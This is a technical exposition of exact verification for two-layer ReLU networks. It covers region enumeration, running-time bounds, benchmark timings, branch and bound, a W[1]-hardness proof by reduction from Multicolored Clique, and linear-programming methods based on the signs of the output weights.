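### From the regions to a verdict

The verifier needs the affine formula for f on each region. With m outputs, computing this formula from the weights takes on the order of m·n·d operations. A verifier that moves between neighbouring regions can get the new formula faster because only one neuron changes, so it only has to add or subtract the term λ_i (w_i·x + b_i).

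The verifier then solves the linear program described earlier for each region and each of the k constraints v_j·y ≤ u_j that define Q, maximizing v_j·f(x). It can stop at the first maximum above u_j, which gives a counterexample, or at the first unbounded program. If neither occurs on any region, the property holds.

When P is bounded, a verifier does not need linear programs at this stage. It only needs to evaluate f at the corners of all the regions inside P, as with the triangles in the worked example. Each corner is the intersection of d hyperplanes, which come from the n neurons or the p inequalities that define P. The verifier can try all C(n + p, d) choices of hyperplanes, solve a system of d linear equations for each, and discard the points outside P. With 100 neurons and a square in the plane, this gives at most C(104, 2) = 5,356 points.

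A network from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, shows how this works. It has three inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs, and predicts whether an insect can live at a given place. If the first output is larger, the prediction is "uninhabitable". The input set is the square on which x3 = 0 and both x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 3. There the weighted sums of the four neurons are

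- 1 − x1 + x2/4,
- x1 + x2/2 − 1,
- x2 − 1,
- (x1 + x2)/2 − 5.

The fourth sum is at most −2 on the square, so its neuron is always inactive. The other three sums give three lines, which divide the square into six regions rather than the maximum of seven because two of the lines meet on its edge, at (1, 0).

Suppose the property is that the second output is never smaller than the first. With h_1, h_2 and h_3 for the outputs of the first three neurons, the first network output minus the second is

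g = 1 − 3h_1 − h_2 + 2h_3.

The six regions have eleven corners between them: the four corners of the square, five points where the lines meet its edges, and two crossings inside. The largest value of g at these points is 2.75, at (1.75, 3). This is the exact maximum on the square, so the property fails and (1.75, 3) is a counterexample. The largest value at the square's four corners is only 1.5.

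### The running time

Ferlez and Shoukry proved the first explicit bound for this method. In the notation used here, with p inequalities for P and k for Q, their Theorem 2 gives the running time

k · O(m · d² · n^(d+2) / d!) · LP(n + p, d),

where LP(a, d) is the time for a linear program with a inequalities and d variables. They assume that P and Q are bounded and full-dimensional. For fixed d and fixed constraint sets, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons.

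The bound is loose because it multiplies the time to find the regions, the time to compute the affine formula and the number of output constraints. The algorithm finds the regions only once, then computes one formula and solves k linear programs on each region, so the time to find the regions should be added instead. For 100 neurons, two inputs, one output and one constraint, the expression inside the O is 2 × 10^8. Adding one neuron at a time requires solving fewer than 340,000 linear programs, including the final one on each region.

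Froese and colleagues (2026) state the result more compactly. Their Lemma 3.4 covers networks with any number of layers and arbitrary polyhedra P and Q, bounded or not. For two layers, it shows that a verifier can decide whether f(P) ⊆ Q in time

n^d · poly(N),

where N is again the encoding size. The polynomial absorbs the linear programs, the number of outputs and constraints, and the extra factors of n in the bound of Ferlez and Shoukry. The same method computes the maximum of f over P, if it exists.

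Exact verification therefore takes polynomial time when the input dimension d is fixed. The exponent still depends on d, and in the next section we consider whether a better algorithm could remove that dependence.

### When the exponent is smaller than d

The number of inputs can overstate the difficulty. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors w_1, …, w_n, and suppose that it has rank r, so that at most r of the rows are linearly independent. Then W = UV for a matrix U with r columns and a matrix V with r rows. Setting z = Vx, neuron i computes

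max(0, u_i·z + b_i),

where u_i is row i of U. The hidden layer depends only on the r numbers in z, however many inputs there are.

When W has rank r, the regions in ℝ^d correspond one to one to the regions that n hyperplanes make in ℝ^r, so there are at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, r) of them. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives this bound by counting regions within the row space of W. A verifier can list the regions in ℝ^r and then solve each linear program in the original variables x, so P can be any polyhedron in ℝ^d. The running time is n^r · poly(N). With 100 neurons, 784 inputs and rank 2, there are at most 5,051 regions.

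This needs the rank to be exactly r, and a little random noise in the weights is enough to destroy it. A matrix that is only close to rank r can still help. Replace each w_i by a nearby vector w_i′ so that the new matrix has rank r. Since max(0, ·) never increases distances, the output of a scalar network changes by at most

Σ |λ_i| · max |(w_i − w_i′)·x|,

with the maximum taken over P. If the simpler network satisfies the property with a larger margin than this, so does the original. If the margin is smaller, the comparison decides nothing.

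A low-dimensional input set P reduces the exponent, just as a low-rank W does. If P fixes all but two of the inputs, the hyperplanes intersect P in lines and the exponent is 2. In general, the exponent is the dimension of the set of vectors Wx for x in P.

The exponent also falls by one if all biases are zero and the question is positivity. All the hyperplanes then pass through the origin, and 100 lines through one point make only 200 regions instead of 5,051. Froese and colleagues (2026) get the same exponent by asking the equivalent question of whether the zonotope Z⁺ lies in the zonotope Z⁻. A zonotope with n generators has O(n^(d−1)) corners. A verifier can list the corners of Z⁺ and test whether each lies in Z⁻ with a linear program, which takes n^(d−1) · poly(N) time.

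### Few undecided neurons

A neuron is stable on P if it never changes between active and inactive there, and undecided otherwise. In a two-layer network it is easy to tell which neurons are stable, because the weighted sum of each hidden neuron is an affine function of the input. Two linear programs give its exact minimum and maximum on P. For a box of radius ε around x*, there is even a formula: neuron i is undecided exactly when

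|w_i·x* + b_i| < ε · (|w_i1| + … + |w_id|).

The verifier can delete each stable inactive neuron, which contributes nothing on P, and add the affine function contributed by each stable active neuron to the output. If s undecided neurons remain, they have at most 2^s activation patterns, and the running time is 2^s · poly(N) for any number of inputs. Exact verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable with respect to s.

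The region bound still applies to the remaining neurons, so the two restrictions together leave fewer patterns to check than either does alone. With s = 20 there are about a million possible patterns, but if the network also has only five inputs, at most 21,700 of them occur.

This doesn't help with the hard instances in which every neuron can switch inside P. Trained networks can be easier to verify. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most neurons were stable along the line segments they tested, although their networks were deep rather than two-layer.

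The number of undecided neurons depends on the network's weights, not just on the function f. For instance, an affine function t equals max(0, t) − max(0, −t), so two undecided neurons can replace one stable neuron without changing any output. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the ReluSplitter benchmark in the 2025 verification competition turns stable neurons in existing verification problems into undecided ones, which leaves the function the same but makes the property harder to verify.

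### Measured running times

Most published timings of exact region-by-region methods are for networks with more than one hidden layer. They still give an idea of the running time for two-layer networks, because it depends mainly on the number of regions. *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (2019), whose networks had two or three hidden layers, reports a running time roughly proportional to the number of regions, and attributes this to the number of linear programs rather than their size. The experiments stopped at four inputs because the number of regions grew too fast with more.

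SyReNN computes the exact affine pieces of a network on a line segment or a polygon. In the plane, it represents each region by its corners in counter-clockwise order and cuts it along the lines where neurons switch, much like the method that adds one neuron at a time. Each cut only requires finding the two edges that the line crosses, so it needs no linear program. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried higher dimensions, but the overhead of tracking all the faces of each region was too high.

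The tool processed 100 line segments for each of three convolutional image networks, all with several hidden layers. This took a total of 20.8 seconds for the smallest network, 183.3 for the middle one and 615.5 for the largest, or about 0.2 to 6.2 seconds per segment on average.

The two-dimensional test of SyReNN used a network from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system that Reluplex also verified. The network has five inputs and 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Each of eight scenarios fixed the speeds of both aircraft and their relative heading, and let the position of the other aircraft vary. SyReNN found between 30,769 and 38,965 affine pieces and took between 10.2 and 13.0 seconds on 16 processor cores. A two-layer network with 300 neurons has at most 45,151 regions on such a slice, so the timings suggest that exact verification of a two-layer network of this size takes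 seconds in two dimensions.

For comparison, Sotoudeh and Thakur ran DeepPoly, a tool that computes outer bounds, on the same slices. With each slice divided into 10,000 parts, DeepPoly took between 127.5 and 152.5 seconds, and its results were still only approximate. SyReNN uses floating-point arithmetic, so its results are exact only up to rounding errors. Its designers suggest rational arithmetic, or a second pass at higher precision, where rounding errors matter.

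Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested a network with one hidden layer in *SEEV*. They verify barrier functions, which are networks b whose positive values mark the states that a controlled system, such as a drone, may safely occupy. The main safety condition applies on the boundary, where b(x) = 0, so the verifier needs to check only the linear regions that meet the boundary. It finds the first of these by searching along a line segment from a safe state to an unsafe one, since b must change sign somewhere on it. It then finds the others by switching one neuron at a time and using linear programs to test whether the neighbouring region also meets the boundary.

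| System | Inputs | Hidden layers × neurons | Boundary regions | SEEV | Earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 4 × 16 | 136 | 0.65 s | 36.7 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 298.7 s |
| Eight-dimensional system | 8 | 2 × 16 | 3,048 | 11.8 s | over 3 hours |
| Eight-dimensional system | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

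Only the network in the first row is a two-layer network. Its 128 neurons could make up to 349,633 regions in three dimensions, and fewer than 2% of that number met the boundary. SEEV spent about 3.6 milliseconds on each of these. At the same rate, checking all 349,633 would take about 21 minutes. The general-purpose solvers dReal and Z3 did not finish this instance within three hours.

Training can also reduce the number of regions. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that makes the activation patterns along the boundary more alike. For the spacecraft network with four hidden layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty reduced the boundary regions from 6,371 to 627. The barrier function still covered as much of the safe region as before. They did not report this experiment for a network with one hidden layer.

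### Branch and bound

The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound instead of listing regions. Each split either divides the input set, as in the worked example, or fixes one undecided neuron as active or inactive.

For two-layer networks, splitting on neurons is closely related to listing regions. Suppose the verifier discards every branch whose constraints leave no full-dimensional set of inputs. Each remaining branch then contains at least one region, and branches at the same depth contain different regions. There are at most n + 1 depths, so the search keeps at most (n + 1)·R(n, d) branches. Branch and bound with this test is therefore also polynomial for fixed d, and good bounds can end it much earlier. Without the test, a verifier may keep splitting branches that contain no inputs.

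α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT took the first three places in the 2025 competition, and all of them use some form of splitting. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which represents the state of each neuron with a 0-1 variable. PyRAT splits the input set for small problems and splits on neurons for larger networks. The ranking is only weak evidence about shallow networks, because most of the benchmarks contain deeper ones.

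Two of the benchmarks consist entirely of networks with one hidden layer. The safeNLP networks classify sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. Each network has 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two outputs, and the verifier has to prove that every point in a box around variants of a sentence belongs to the same class. There are 1,080 such problems with a limit of 20 seconds each, for a total of six hours, the maximum the rules allow per benchmark.

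The region bound for 128 neurons and 30 inputs is about 2 × 10^29, so no verifier could list that many regions in 20 seconds. A complete verifier can succeed here only if the box leaves few neurons undecided or if the verifier's bounds settle most branches early. The networks were trained to be robust on such boxes, which should help the bounds settle branches early.

The other benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 3-SAT formulas written as networks, similar to those in the hardness proofs. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons, where v is between 2 and 100 and c is between v and 5v. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the correct answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can be used to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. The smallest networks have two inputs and at most 14 hidden neurons, so there are at most 106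 regions to check. The largest can have 100 inputs and 700 hidden neurons, and even trying all 2^100 truth assignments would take far less computation than checking every region that the bound allows.

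## Can the dimension be taken out of the exponent?

Listing the regions takes n^d · poly(N) time, so each additional input can multiply the work by the number of neurons. A fixed-parameter algorithm, which runs in g(d) · poly(N) time, would be far better, even if g grew quickly. Such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist, because it could be used to find cliques in graphs much faster than researchers believe possible.

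### How much a fixed power would save

Suppose that a verifier needed (d + 1)^d · n³ steps. With five inputs this is 7,776 · n³, compared with n⁵ for a method that lists regions. At a billion steps per second, the times would be:

| Neurons n | n⁵ steps | 7,776 · n³ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 3,200 years | 90 days |

Doubling the number of neurons multiplies n⁵ by 32 but n³ only by 8.

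A fixed-parameter algorithm would also run in polynomial time when the dimension grows slowly with the network. For instance, (d + 1)^d stays below n as long as d is at most about log n / log log n, whereas n^d is not polynomial if d grows with n.

There was some reason to hope for such an algorithm. The factor (d + 1)^d comes from the related problem of testing whether a single ReLU layer is injective. The previous method for that problem also took time of order n^d, but Froese and colleagues (2024) solved it in (d + 1)^d · poly(N) time.

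In *Open Problem*, presented at the learning theory conference COLT, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same is possible for positivity, which they stated as an equivalent question about zonotopes. They knew that the problem is NP-hard in general and solvable in polynomial time for constant d, but neither fact settles whether d has to be in the exponent. The question is also of interest outside machine learning, because the same zonotope problems arise in robotics, control, signal processing and pattern recognition.

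Three of the four researchers who posed the question, now working with Moritz Stargalla, answered it in the negative. Froese and colleagues (2026) presented the result at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and extended it in September 2026. (The COLT question had another half, about Lipschitz constants of convex networks, where Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, also proved hardness.)

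### One input per colour

The proof is a reduction from Multicolored Clique. In this problem, every vertex of a graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether the graph contains k pairwise adjacent vertices, one of each colour. Like the clique problem without colours, the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to k.

The task is to turn such a graph into a two-layer network whose input dimension depends only on k. Froese and colleagues (2026) use one input x_c for each colour c. Because x_c is a real number, its value can encode which vertex of colour c is chosen, however many there are. A larger graph with the same number of colours therefore needs more neurons but no more inputs.

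Each vertex v gets a positive integer ω(v) as its label. Setting x_c = ω(v) means choosing v as the vertex of colour c. The network has to reward inputs that equal labels and pairs of chosen vertices that are connected by an edge.

Both rewards use the same building block, a spike made of three neurons:

spike_a(t) = max(0, (t + a)/a) − 2·max(0, t/a) + max(0, (t − a)/a).

The spike formed by the three neurons is zero up to t = −a, rises linearly to 1 at t = 0, and falls linearly back to zero at t = a. It stays at zero after that because the neurons' slopes add up to 1/a − 2/a + 1/a = 0.

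For each colour c, the network computes

p_c(x_c) = Σ spike_{1/8}(x_c − ω(v)),

where the sum runs over the vertices v of colour c. This is 1 if x_c is exactly a label of that colour, and it is positive only if x_c lies within 1/8 of one. Since the labels are different integers, the spikes don't overlap.

For each pair of colours r and l, the network also computes

s_{r,l}(x_r, x_l) = Σ spike_{1/4}(x_r + x_l − ω(v) − ω(w)),

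where the sum runs over the edges between a vertex v of colour r and a vertex w of colour l. In the plane with coordinates x_r and x_l, each edge produces a diagonal stripe around the line x_r + x_l = ω(v) + ω(w). The value is 1 along the middle of a stripe and zero outside the stripes.

The whole network is the sum of all these functions,

f(x) = Σ p_c(x_c) + Σ s_{r,l}(x_r, x_l).

With three neurons per vertex and three per edge, it has 3(|V| + |E|) hidden neurons, where |V| and |E| are the numbers of vertices and edges. (Edges between vertices of the same colour play no role, so we can delete them first.)

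### Labels with distinct sums

An edge test depends only on the sum x_r + x_l, so no two pairs of vertices may have the same sum. If the red vertices were labeled 1 and 2 and the blue ones 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would produce a stripe at 5, and the unconnected pair 2 and 3 would also pass the test because its sum is 5 too.

A Sidon set is a set of integers whose pairwise sums are all different. For example, the sums of two different elements of {1, 2, 4, 8} are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12. A greedy algorithm can build a larger set by going through the positive integers in order and keeping each number that creates no repeated sum. Once it has kept m numbers, a new number z repeats a sum only if z + a = b + c for some kept numbers a, b and c. That excludes at most m³ values of z, so the algorithm can label |V| vertices with numbers that are all at most |V|³.

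Powers of two would also have distinct sums and need only polynomially many bits, but the smaller labels keep every weight and bias in the network at most polynomially large. Each hidden neuron also has only one or two inputs. The hardness result therefore holds even for two-layer networks with sparse connections and moderate weights.

### Why the maximum reveals a clique

The sum f has k terms for colours and C(k, 2) terms for pairs of colours, and each term lies between 0 and 1. Hence f never exceeds

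T = k + C(k, 2).

If the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, we can set each x_c to the label of the clique's vertex of colour c. Every colour term is then 1. Every pair term is also 1, because the two vertices are connected and the sum of their labels lies in the middle of a stripe. So f reaches T.

Suppose that f(x) > T − 1 at some point x. Then every term is positive, because if one were zero, the others would add up to at most T − 1. Since each p_c is positive, x_c lies within 1/8 of the label of exactly one vertex v_c. For any two colours r and l, the sum x_r + x_l is therefore within 1/4 of ω(v_r) + ω(v_l). Since s_{r,l} is positive, x_r + x_l is also within 1/4 of the label sum of some edge. Both label sums are integers and differ by less than 1/2, so they are equal. By the Sidon property, the edge connects v_r and v_l. This holds for every pair of colours, so the vertices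 v_1, …, v_k form a clique.

The maximum of f is therefore T if the clique exists and at most T − 1 otherwise. The widths 1/8 and 1/4 work because two small errors in the inputs change the sum by at most 1/4, which is too little to reach the stripe of another edge.

### A graph with four vertices

In an example with three colours, the red vertices are labelled 1 and 2, the blue vertex 4 and the green vertex 8, and the edges are 1–4, 2–8 and 4–8. The network has three inputs and 3(4 + 3) = 21 hidden neurons, and T = 3 + 3 = 6. The stripes lie at x_red + x_blue = 5, x_red + x_green = 10 and x_blue + x_green = 12.

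The graph has no multicoloured clique, because neither red vertex is connected to both of the others. The network's values at three inputs are:

| Input (red, blue, green) | Colour terms | Red–blue | Red–green | Blue–green | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 8) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (2, 4, 8) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (1.5, 3.5, 8.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row shows why the colour terms are necessary. Three stripes can meet at a point that encodes no vertices, and without the colour terms this point would look like a clique. With them, the maximum of f is 5, so the property f ≤ 5 holds.

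Adding the edge 1–8 creates a clique. It also adds three neurons and a stripe at x_red + x_green = 9, and f(1, 4, 8) rises to 6, so (1, 4, 8) is now a counterexample to the property f ≤ 5.

A verifier could settle either case immediately, because 21 neurons in three dimensions divide the space into at most 1,562 regions, and 24 neurons divide it into at most 2,325. The problem becomes hard only as k grows.

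### Removing the biases

To turn the question into positivity, change the output constant and let

g(x) = f(x) − (T − 1).

The maximum of g is 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 otherwise, so g is positive somewhere exactly when there is a clique.

The network still has biases because the spikes are at specific positions. Froese and colleagues (2026) remove the biases by adding an input y. They replace each hidden bias b with b·y, and the output constant −(T − 1) with −(T − 1)·|y|, which takes two more neurons. The resulting function h has k + 1 inputs and no biases, and h(x, 1) = g(x).

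It remains to check that h has no new positive points:

- If y > 0, then h(x, y) = y · g(x/y), because a network without biases scales with its input. So h is positive there only if g is positive somewhere.
- If y = 0, all the spikes of one colour or pair collapse onto the same place, and their three neurons cancel. For a colour term, 8·max(0, x) − 16·max(0, x) + 8·max(0, x) = 0. Hence h(x, 0) = 0.
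- If y < 0, every neuron's weighted sum has the opposite sign to its value at (−x, −y). Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the values h(−x, −y) and h(x, y) differ by a sum of affine functions. Within each spike these add up to zero, just as the slopes did, so h(x, y) = h(−x, −y) and the case y > 0 applies.

So h is positive somewhere exactly when the graph has the clique. Removing the biases strengthens the result because the problem then stays hard on arbitrarily small boxes around the origin, as in the earlier NP-hardness proof. The function h also takes negative values, for example at x = 0 and y = 1 if k ≥ 2. A bias-free network with one output reaches every real number if it takes both signs, so deciding whether such a network reaches every real number is also W[1]-hard.

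### Lower bounds on the running time

Positivity is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d, even without biases. If an algorithm solved it in g(d) · poly(N) time, we could decide whether any coloured graph has the clique in g(k + 1) · poly(|V|) time by building the network h and running the algorithm on it. W[1] would then equal FPT. Positivity is a special case of exact verification, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would have the same consequence.

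The reduction also gives a more precise comparison of running times. The encoding size N of the network is at most a fixed power of |V|. Suppose that an algorithm decided positivity in time

ρ(d) · N^{o(d)},

where ρ is any computable function. It would solve Multicolored Clique in time ρ(k + 1) · |V|^{o(k)}. The ETH implies that no clique algorithm is this fast, so under the ETH no positivity algorithm is either, and listing the regions is essentially optimal in the worst case.

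The bound's only unproved assumption is the claim about cliques. A verifier with a much smaller exponent would also be a breakthrough on a central graph problem.

This comparison works only if d grows no faster than linearly with k. With one input for every pair of colours, d would be about k²/2. W[1]-hardness would still follow, but the same argument would rule out only exponents that grow more slowly than √d.

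Froese and colleagues (2026) leave open whether a smaller improvement is possible, to n^{cd} time for some constant c < 1. Their reduction does not rule out c = 1/2. In a dense graph, the number of edges and n are both on the order of |V|², so n^{d/2} is roughly |V|^k, which is about the time needed to try every choice of k vertices. For 1,000 neurons and six inputs, halving the exponent would reduce 10^18 steps to 10^9.

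### Approximating the maximum

Froese and colleagues (2026) conclude that approximating the maximum of a two-layer network over a polyhedron, within any multiplicative factor, is also W[1]-hard with respect to d. On the box where every input lies between 0 and |V|³, the maximum of g is 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 if not, so any such approximation would tell the two cases apart, as in the earlier NP-hardness argument. The same lower bound on the running time follows under the ETH.

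This depends on where zero lies. The function f differs from g only by a constant, and the maximum of f is either T or at most T − 1. For k = 10, these values are 55 and 54. An estimate that may be off by 5% can't distinguish the two cases, so the reduction gives no evidence that such an estimate is hard to compute. An estimate with an additive error below 1/2 can, so it is W[1]-hard to compute.

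### Between W[1] and W[P]

Positivity is W[1]-hard, and the best known upper limit on its difficulty is the class W[P], which contains W[1], W[2] and all the other numbered levels and lies inside XP. A problem with parameter d is in W[P] if every yes-instance has a proof of at most g(d) · log N bits that an algorithm can check in fixed-parameter time. NP, by comparison, allows proofs of any polynomial length.

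Positivity without biases meets this condition. If f is positive anywhere, it is positive at a corner of some region inside the box [−1, 1]^d. A list of d hyperplanes that meet at that corner, chosen from those of the n neurons and the 2d sides of the box, proves that f is positive somewhere, because a verifier can compute the corner and evaluate f there. With 1,000 neurons and five inputs, the list takes 50 bits, while an activation pattern takes 1,000.

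The same argument does not put positivity in W[1]. Roughly speaking, a W[1] algorithm can prepare tables in advance, but once it has guessed the proof, the number of steps it takes may depend only on d. Evaluating f at the guessed corner takes too long because it means adding up the outputs of n neurons, and the number of steps grows with n.

Froese and colleagues (2026) don't know whether positivity for two-layer networks lies in any numbered level of the W-hierarchy, or whether it is W[2]-hard. They suggest first trying a related hierarchy whose classes are defined by circuits with threshold gates. A threshold gate tests whether enough of its inputs are true, which resembles how an output neuron adds up the hidden layer. The answer would change little for someone designing a verifier, since W[1]-hardness already makes a fixed-parameter algorithm implausible.

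### Particular networks

The lower bounds concern the worst network of each size, and the networks in the proof are unusual. Their hyperplanes form k + C(k, 2) parallel families, and each spike depends on three neurons that cancel exactly. The networks also have to be very wide before the clique problem they encode becomes difficult. With five colours, four vertices of each colour and 80 edges, the network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The general bound allows about 2 × 10^10 regions, but trying all 4^5 = 1,024 choices of one vertex per colour quickly solves the clique problem. With ten colours, 100 vertices of each colour and half of the possible edges, there are 10^20 choices, and the network has 678,000 neurons.

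Soltanalian's result on random noise does not extend to these networks either, since his construction has one input per logical variable. Noise that his networks tolerate would destroy the colour spikes here. An error of 0.0005 in an input weight of 8 would move a neuron's switching point near the label 10,000 by about 0.6, which is five times the distance from the centre of a spike to its edge.

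For a given network, the running time depends on how many regions the network actually has. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a paper on proving the stability of controlled systems, treats the similar problem of deciding whether a network is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else in a set. This problem is coNP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the input already includes the corners of all the regions. The experiments in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) fit this pattern, since the time to list the regions rose with their number and made up most of the total computing time.

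A guarantee for practical networks would need an assumption that keeps the regions few and easy to list. Froese and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear which assumptions would be natural, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. As alternatives, they name restricted architectures, such as convex networks, and training methods that make the finished network easy to verify.

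## What the signs of the output weights allow

Every hardness proof above uses hidden neurons with positive output weights. Without such neurons, a verifier can find the maximum of f with a single linear program in any dimension. If only k neurons have positive output weights, 2^k linear programs are enough.

To see why, write z_i for the weighted sum w_i·x + b_i of neuron i and group the neurons by sign:

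f(x) = c + p(x) − q(x),

where p(x) is the sum of λ_i max(0, z_i) over the neurons with λ_i > 0, and q(x) is the sum of |λ_i| max(0, z_i) over those with λ_i < 0. The function max(0, z_i) is convex, i.e. its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. So p and q are both convex, and −q is concave. Maximising a concave function is easy because it has no local maxima apart from the global one. The difficulty comes from p.

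### One linear program for a lower bound

If no output weight is positive, f = c − q, and the maximum of f over P is the optimum of this linear program:

- maximise c − Σ |λ_i| y_i,
- subject to y_i ≥ 0 and y_i ≥ w_i·x + b_i for every neuron i,
- and the inequalities that define P.

The variables are x and one number y_i per neuron. The constraints allow y_i to exceed max(0, z_i), but this only lowers the objective, so the two are equal at an optimum. The program has d + n variables, and solving it takes polynomial time however large d is.

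For a convex two-layer network f, meaning one whose output weights are all nonnegative, a single linear program decides whether a lower bound f ≥ t holds on P. The bound holds exactly when the maximum of −f on P is at most −t, and a linear program can compute this maximum because −f has no positive output weights.

For example, take

g(x) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, 1 − x1) + max(0, 1 − x2)

on the square [0, 1]². Each neuron by itself can output zero, so interval arithmetic only shows that g ≥ 0. The linear program gives the true minimum, 1. There is also a short proof of this: each neuron's output is at least its weighted sum, and the three weighted sums add up to 1. Linear programming duality yields a similar proof for every convex network on a bounded P, except that it may multiply each weighted sum by a number between 0 and 1 before adding.

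The same program works for deeper convex networks, with one variable for each neuron in each layer. All weights after the first layer are nonnegative, so making a variable larger than necessary cannot reduce the output.

Upper bounds on convex networks can be harder to verify than lower bounds. The maximum-cut network f(x) = Σ |x_i − x_j| is convex, so one linear program can verify f ≥ t on a box, but no polynomial-time algorithm can verify f ≤ t there unless P = NP.

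### A few neurons with positive weights

An elementary argument extends the method to networks with some positive output weights. If λ is positive, λ max(0, z) is the larger of 0 and λz. Suppose that k neurons have positive output weights. For each subset S of these k neurons, let

f_S(x) = c + Σ_{i in S} λ_i z_i − q(x).

This replaces each positive term of f by λ_i z_i or by 0, and neither is larger than the original term. Hence f_S(x) ≤ f(x) for every x. If S consists of exactly those of the k neurons that are active at x, then f_S(x) = f(x). The maximum of f is therefore the largest of the maxima of the functions f_S.

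Each f_S is concave, so one linear program finds its maximum. The total running time is 2^k · poly(N), so exact verification is fixed-parameter tractable in k. If the largest of these maxima exceeds the permitted limit, the point that attains it is a counterexample.

In the earlier example,

f(x) = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) − max(0, x1 + x2)

on the box [−1, 1]², neurons 1 and 2 have positive weights, so k = 2 and there are four programs:

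| S | f_S | Maximum on the box |
|---|---|---|
| neither neuron | −max(0, x1 + x2) | 0, for instance at (0, 0) |
| neuron 1 | x1 − x2 − max(0, x1 + x2) | 2, at (1, −1) |
| neuron 2 | x2 − x1 − max(0, x1 + x2) | 2, at (−1, 1) |
| both neurons | −max(0, x1 + x2) | 0, for instance at (0, 0) |

The maximum is 2, as before. Neurons 1 and 2 are never active together, but including the last program doesn't change the maximum. The programs don't force the neurons in S to be active, and a choice of S that matches no input can't give a value above the true maximum.

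Two programs would also have been enough, because the first two neurons share a hyperplane and add up to |x1 − x2|, which is the larger of x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. In general, max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z, so a verifier can merge all the neurons on one hyperplane into a single neuron and an affine function. Only merged neurons that are undecided on P and have a positive weight count towards k.

The 3-SAT network of Sälzer and Lange is a hard case. Its positive part, Σ |x_i − 1/2|, has one hyperplane for each of the v logical variables, so the factor 2^k is 2^v and the method solves one program for each truth assignment.

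The number of programs depends on the direction of the bound as well as on the network. Verifying an upper bound takes 2^k programs. Verifying a lower bound reverses the signs of all the output weights, so it takes 2^(n−k). If 10 of 100 neurons have positive output weights, the upper bound takes 1,024 programs and the lower bound takes about 10^27.

### Comparison with splitting on every neuron

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved a similar result that ignores the signs. They start from a common convex relaxation. If z_i ranges from l_i < 0 to u_i > 0 on P, the relaxation replaces y_i = max(0, z_i) by three inequalities:

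- y_i ≥ 0,
- y_i ≥ z_i,
- y_i ≤ u_i (z_i − l_i)/(u_i − l_i).

These constraints describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. For one hidden layer, they showed that splitting P by the signs of all n weighted sums makes the relaxation exact. This requires solving up to 2^n linear programs, which they consider impractical for large networks.

The third inequality matters only for neurons with positive output weights. For the others, the objective already pushes y_i down to max(0, z_i). A branch-and-bound verifier for two-layer networks therefore never has to split on a neuron with a negative output weight, although such a split may tighten the bounds l_i and u_i of other neurons.

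Anderson and colleagues also bound the error of the relaxation by a sum with different terms for positive and negative weights. A simpler bound follows from comparing the relaxation with f at the same input, namely the one where the relaxation attains its optimum. Only neurons with positive weights can then make the relaxation too large, and the error is at most

Σ λ_i · u_i |l_i| / (u_i + |l_i|),

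summed over the undecided neurons with λ_i > 0. This is never larger than their bound. It suggests splitting first on the neurons with the largest terms, but this need not be the best order. Anderson and colleagues proved that finding the single split that leaves the smallest error is NP-hard.

### Few inputs and few positive weights

In low dimension, most of the 2^k subsets are unnecessary. A subset S is needed only if it is the set of active neurons on some region that the k hyperplanes of the positively weighted neurons cut out. There are at most C(k, 0) + … + C(k, d) of these regions, so the running time is k^d · poly(N) instead of n^d · poly(N). For 1,000 neurons and three inputs, with 20 positive output weights, the numbers of linear programs are at most:

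| Method | Linear programs |
|---|---|
| One for each region of all 1,000 hyperplanes | 166,667,501 |
| One for each subset of the 20 neurons | 1,048,576 |
| One for each region of the 20 hyperplanes | 1,351 |

The programs in the last two rows are larger, because they have a variable for each of the other 980 neurons.

This doesn't conflict with the W[1]-hardness in d. In the network built from a coloured graph, two of the three neurons in every spike have positive output weights, so k grows with the graph.

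### Input sets with few corners

The shape of P can determine whether an upper bound on a convex network is easy to verify. Every point of a bounded polyhedron is a weighted average of its corners, and a convex function's value at such an average is at most its largest value at the corners. A convex network therefore reaches its maximum over a bounded P at a corner, so a verifier only has to evaluate the network at each corner.

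A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, but a simplex has only d + 1. The L1 ball of radius ε around x*, which contains the inputs whose coordinates differ from those of x* by at most ε in total, has 2d: the points that change one coordinate by +ε or −ε. For an image with 784 pixels, this means 1,568 evaluations for the L1 ball and about 10^236 for the box. (The L1 ball has few corners but 2^d facets, so the verifier should receive its centre and radius instead of a list of inequalities.)

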